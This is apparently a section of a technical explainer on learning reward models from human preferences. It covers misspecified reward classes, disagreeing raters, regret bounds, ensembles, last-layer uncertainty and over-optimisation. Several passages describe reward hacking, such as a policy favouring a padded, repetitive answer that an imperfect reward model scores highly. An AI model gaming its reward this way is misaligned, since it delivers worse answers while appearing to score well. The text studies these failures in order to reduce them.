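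## What happens when the assumptions fail or the reward model is a large network?

Coverage requires the true reward to be in the class and the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model for that one reward. If either condition fails, the confidence set still shrinks as labels arrive, but the reward estimates may not become more accurate.

### A true reward outside the class

Suppose answers A, B and C are one, two and three pages long, and the reward class contains only the functions θ × length, with θ between -2 and 2. The true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, so people like B best. An optimistic learner with A as its reference starts with C, whose advantage over A could be as large as 4. C beats A 73% of the time, which matches a reward difference of 1, or θ = 0.5. With a radius of 10, the confidence set contains values of θ from 0.34 to 0.66 after 1,000 such comparisons, and from 0.48 to 0.52 after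 100,000. All of these values rank C above B, so the learner shows C forever and gets 1 less reward per round than it would by showing B.

The one-round inequality fails because it requires at least one reward function in the confidence set to assign some answer an advantage at least as large as the best answer's true advantage. B's true reward is 2 higher than A's, but after 1,000 labels no reward function in the set assigns any answer an advantage above 1.33.

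θ = 0.5 predicts the labels on A and C perfectly, so those labels don't reveal the problem. Labels on A and B would reveal it, because θ = 0.5 predicts that B wins 62% of the time and B actually wins 88%. If the learner had compared only A and B, its confidence set would have shrunk around θ = 2 instead. Which wrong reward remains in the set therefore depends on which pairs the learner compares.

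### Raters who disagree

Now suppose the class is large enough, but half the raters prefer A to B by 4 and the other half prefer B to A by 4. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks their favourite 98% of the time. If every label comes from a randomly drawn rater, A wins half the comparisons. After 1,000 labels and with the same radius of 10, the set contains only reward differences between -0.28 and 0.28, which implies that raters are nearly indifferent even though each has a strong preference.

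No test of fit on these labels can detect the mistake, because indifferent raters would produce the same distribution of labels. A developer can tell polarised raters from indifferent ones by having each rater label the same pair twice and recording who gave each label. A rater's two labels agree 96% of the time if the raters are polarised and 50% of the time if they are indifferent.

For a developer who wants the highest average reward, indifference happens to be right here. With unequal groups, the fitted reward can even rank A and B in the wrong order. If 60% of raters prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 4, B has the higher average reward, by 0.4. But A wins 53.6% of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.14. This happens because the sigmoid flattens out, so a strong preference affects the win rate only a little more than a moderate one.

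Pooling can also create cyclic preferences even when each rater is consistent. If three equal-sized groups of raters strongly hold the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B in about two thirds of comparisons, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) computes confidence intervals for reward differences, allowing for variation between raters, and uses them when choosing among 128 sampled answers to a prompt. For one pair of answers, the interval runs from -1.14 to 1.18, so either could have the higher reward. For another, it runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which favors one answer. Such intervals help avoid choices based on weak evidence, but they can't determine which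 raters' rewards the policy should optimize.

### Several imperfect sources

If raters are imperfect judges of one agreed target reward, the damage from their errors can be bounded. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that compares its own trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy in each of T episodes. M sources independently label each pair. Each source's preference probability may deviate from the ideal one, depending on the history, but each source's absolute deviations add up to at most W over the run. (W and T are ω and K in the paper.) Regret is measured in the probability of beating the reference.

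For linear rewards with d features and known dynamics, their algorithm has regret of order

d√(T/M) + dW,

up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of the larger of √(T/M) and W. The argument for the W part is short. Let one of two actions beat the reference with probability 1/2 + W/T and the other with probability 1/2, and let every source toss a fair coin. The sources stay within their budget, the labels reveal nothing, and a learner that guesses loses about W/2 in total.

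More sources reduce only the first term, so they stop helping when M reaches about T/W², ignoring d and constants. With 10,000 episodes, if each source's probabilities are off by 0.1 percentage points on average, W is 10 and up to about 100 sources are useful. At 0.5 points the limit is four sources, and at 1 point it is one. Adding episodes has a similar limit. If the average error stays at ε, W equals εT, and the regret per episode cannot be guaranteed to fall below the order of ε, however many episodes are run.

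When the dynamics are unknown, the bound gains a term that grows like √T and does not shrink as M increases. All the sources judge the same trajectories, so extra labels add no observations of the environment.

A learner that pools the labels and ignores the deviations can do far worse. Shi and colleagues give a case in which its regret is of order W√T or T, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 episodes and W = 100, the learner suffers a constant loss per episode even though the deviations average one percentage point. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to labels on pairs about which the learner has little other data, because a biased label moves the estimate most there.

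### What a larger radius can repair

If the designer knows W, a simpler remedy is to add 2W to the radius. This restores coverage because, with squared error on the labels, a deviation of Δ shifts a candidate's expected loss relative to the truth by at most 2Δ. The eluder argument then gives regret of order √(d_E W T), where d_E is the eluder dimension, while weighting achieves order d_E W. With W = 100, T = 10,000 and d_E = 10, these are about 3,200 for the larger radius and 1,000 for weighting.

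The designer has to choose W without knowing its true value. Shi and colleagues suggest assuming a budget of √(T/M), which does not increase the order of the regret. If the true deviations exceed the assumed budget, the guarantee no longer holds, and the algorithm gives no warning.

A small misfit of the class is similar. Suppose some member is within ε of the true reward difference on every pair. Its expected log-loss then exceeds that of f* by at most ε²/8 per label, or a total of 125 over 100,000 labels if ε is 0.1. Adding an allowance of this size to the radius can keep the closest member in the set, but the allowance grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average width levels off at order κε√d_E.

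No choice of radius helps in the example with page lengths. The longest answer is best for every positive θ and the shortest for every negative θ, so B is never the unique best answer, and neither optimism nor pessimism leads to it. A larger radius doesn't help with polarised raters either. An interval wide enough to include both 4 and -4 would still describe one unknown number, but the raters have two known, conflicting values. Both cases need a different class of reward functions, with more features or a separate reward for each group.

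### Why large networks escape the theory

A richer class reduces misfit but makes the other quantities in the bounds explode. The smallest building block of a neural network is already too much. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, wᵀx + b), where x is a vector of d inputs. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that if the weights and the bias together have length at most R, the eluder dimension at precision ε is at least

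(R/4ε)^(d/2).

With R = 2, ε = 0.05 and d = 20 inputs, that is 10 billion. For linear functions it is of order d log(R/ε), which is about 74 with the same values.

The proof places many well-separated points on a sphere. For each point, some ReLU unit is slightly positive there and zero at all the others. Single ReLU units can therefore reproduce the earlier class, in which one of a million answers is good. Foster and Rakhlin use ReLU units to show the limits of regret bounds based on this dimension.

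Nonlinearity alone does not make the eluder dimension large. Li and colleagues also study parity functions, which multiply a chosen subset of d inputs, each 1 or -1. The eluder dimension of this class is at most d, although writing the functions as a monotone function of linear features would take at least about 2^(d/2) features.

The radius is also a problem. A covering argument adds at least about one unit per weight, so a network with several billion weights would get a radius in the billions. A reward function that gives both options even odds in every comparison has a total log-loss of only 693,000 on a million comparisons, so such a set would not exclude it. Thresholds computed from the learner's own running predictions avoid counting weights, but nobody can enumerate the settings of a large network that fit the data, so practical systems use substitutes for the exact set.

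### Ensembles

The most common substitute for a confidence set is an ensemble, a handful of reward networks trained from different random starting points. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing such methods, describes the usual approach, which takes the networks' average as the reward estimate and sets the bounds a fixed multiple of their standard deviation above and below it. To save computing, the networks often share one pretrained language model and differ only in a small output network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), developers have optimised policies against the ensemble's mean, its lowest score, or its mean with a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

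At best, an ensemble samples a few points from the confidence set. If every network fits the labels within the radius, their disagreement about a pair is a lower bound on the true width, but the regret bounds require an upper one. In the four-candidate example, networks trained on comparisons of A with B might all resemble f1, and the ensemble would then show no uncertainty about C.

Disagreement between networks over individual rewards can also overstate uncertainty, because networks that agree about every comparison may still assign rewards that differ by a constant. *RewardUQ* limits this offset by penalizing the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair.

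Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the blind spot precise. Suppose each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J - 1)/J),

while their expected disagreement is σ²(1 - ρ)(J - 1)/J. As ρ rises, the averaged score becomes less reliable and the models agree more. With five models and ρ = 0.5, averaging removes only 40% of the variance. In one of their audits of real models, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

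The error that all the models share cannot be identified from their scores. If we add any function h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error, the scores don't change, and neither does the disagreement between models. Detecting the shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct.

Errors that the models share limit how much averaging helps when a system searches for high-scoring answers. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails and the system keeps the answer with the highest average score out of K samples, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, since it does not affect the choice. For K = 32, the limit is 2.6σ with one model, 2.0σ with five models whose errors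 have correlation ρ = 0.5, and 1.2σ with five models whose errors are independent.

### An ellipsoid on the last layer

The second stand-in freezes the network and uses the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features of a linear reward, so the ellipsoid for comparisons applies directly. The Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method, gives the same kind of matrix as the ellipsoid's, starting from a Gaussian prior on the last-layer weights.

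The ellipsoid doesn't account for uncertainty about the features. If the network maps a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to almost the same feature vector, the ellipsoid gives their reward difference a confidence interval of near-zero width, regardless of the labels. This is another case of misspecification, because no function in the reward class separates the two proofs, and training can push the policy toward such wrong answers.

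Some methods account for uncertainty in more of the network than its last layer. LoRA trains small additions to a network's weights, and a Laplace approximation over those additions also covers changes in the features. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models of this kind reduced over-optimisation when a system picked the best of several answers. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA additions resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers. Both findings are consistent with the idea that last-layer methods leave out some of the uncertainty.

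### Training the reward model as an adversary

The third stand-in keeps the confidence set in the theory and replaces the search with gradient descent. It comes from Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025. In each episode, the method, PbPO, does two things:

- It trains an exploring policy whose average features differ from those of the previous policy in the direction with the least data, and collects comparisons between answers from the two.
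- It picks the policy whose advantage over the previous policy is largest in the worst case over the log-loss confidence set.

The second step is pessimistic, which normally suits fixed data, but it works online here because the first step explores. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most the width between the best policy and the previous one. The exploring policy is chosen to maximize the ellipsoid bound on this width, so the best policy's bound is no larger, and the determinant argument limits the sum of these bounds. For a linear reward that the class contains, the regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithms, counting only the pessimistic policies and not the exploring ones.

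The practical version drops the constraint and instead trains the reward model to minimise the policy's advantage plus a constant times the log-loss, alternating with policy updates. It doesn't compute a radius, and the gradient steps find an unfavourable reward function near the current one, not necessarily the worst in any set. In the main experiments, the reward model is a linear layer on a frozen language model, so the limits of the last-layer approach also apply.

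Jia tested PbPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 as the labeller and 300 episodes of 32 comparisons each. The scores below are average accuracies on five benchmarks: BBH (reasoning), AGIEval, ARC-C and MMLU (knowledge and exams), and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO, fixed comparisons | 49.7 | 65.9 |
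| PPO, with a reward model from fixed comparisons | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| Training on the best of 10 sampled answers | 49.6 | 67.5 |
| PbPO, one reward per answer | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, one reward per token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

The better version of PbPO scores 6.8 points higher than the strongest baseline on LLaMA2 and 4.8 points higher on Qwen2. However, training on the best of 10 answers scored slightly higher on BBH with Qwen2 (68.2 against 68.0). In an ablation, fitting the reward model first and then optimising the policy, without the adversarial step, did significantly worse. Removing the exploring policy also lowered the final scores. The reward model failed to learn when the log-loss had zero weight, while weights of 0.04 and 0.1 gave similar results.

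The gains are large, and the ablation supports the adversarial step. But the benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not how much the labeller likes them, so they do not test whether the worst-case reward was a valid lower bound on the labeller's true reward.

### Does coverage survive optimisation?

As a policy trains against a reward model, its answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved. The coefficient can be large. If the policy ends up writing only a kind of answer that made up 1% of the training data, the mean squared error on its answers can be 100 times the training average. The bound gives no guarantee for kinds of answer that never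 appeared in the training data.

Calibration on held-out data has the same weakness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict quantiles of the reward, then adjust its intervals on held-out examples until they contain the required share of the true scores. Their theorem guarantees that the intervals will contain the same share for new answers only if the new and held-out answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Answers from a policy that has since learned to score highly do not meet that condition.

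Choosing the highest-scoring answer causes problems even before any policy training. If each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true reward, and the errors on 32 answers are independent, all 32 intervals are correct only 3% of the time. The highest-scoring answer is more likely than average to have an interval that misses the true reward.

The intervals may still be useful for weighting answers during training. GRPO, a common training method, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the mean for a group of answers to the same prompt. Pan and colleagues give an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip, in which a padded, repetitive answer gets a reward of 20 and a good short answer gets 8. The group mean is 9, so training discourages the good answer (a score of -0.15) and strongly encourages the padded one (+1.66). Their method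 reduces the influence of answers with wide intervals. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO across three preference datasets, which supports the weighting but doesn't show that the intervals have the claimed coverage.

*RewardUQ* tests calibration more directly, by checking whether the upper and lower bounds on preference probabilities contain the observed frequencies on evaluation data. Performance depended most on the model's size and initialisation, and much of the earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward prediction. The evaluation data are a fixed set of human comparisons, so good scores do not establish that the bounds hold on answers a policy finds by optimising against those bounds.

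### Do the stand-ins reduce over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation means that the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Afrin and Shihab measured a mild form of it with five reward models and 320 school mathematics problems, reserving 120 of the problems for the final test. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and the system chose the answer with the highest combined score. They measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct.

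The full ensemble's main benefit over single models was that it overstated the chosen answer's score less, by 0.107 on a calibrated scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8).

No way of combining the five scores chose detectably better answers than the plain average. Taking the lowest score, the nearest equivalent of pessimism over a confidence set, was right on 10.8% of the 120 problems and the average on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. A perfect selector would have been right on about 37%. However, the generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt, and a test with so few correct answers could easily miss a moderate difference between rules.

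Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on the overstatement in advance from held-out data. The certificate was valid in all 855 settings, but with only 80 pairs of answers its limit was never better than the range of the scores, which made it useless. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. A pilot that trained policies with DPO, using three random seeds, neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. Their guarantees extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores if the errors stay calibrated given the history, but not to a policy and its training data that evolve together.

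Earlier results are consistent with this. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not remove errors that all members share, and that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward training begins. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes the remaining failures to a lack of information about answers unlike the training data.

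Even measuring the problem is hard where no exact check exists. Researchers often use a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality, but noise in that model can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different families, their rank correlation was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and -0.21 on open-ended prompts. Whether a policy appears over-optimised on open-ended prompts can therefore depend on which model scores it.
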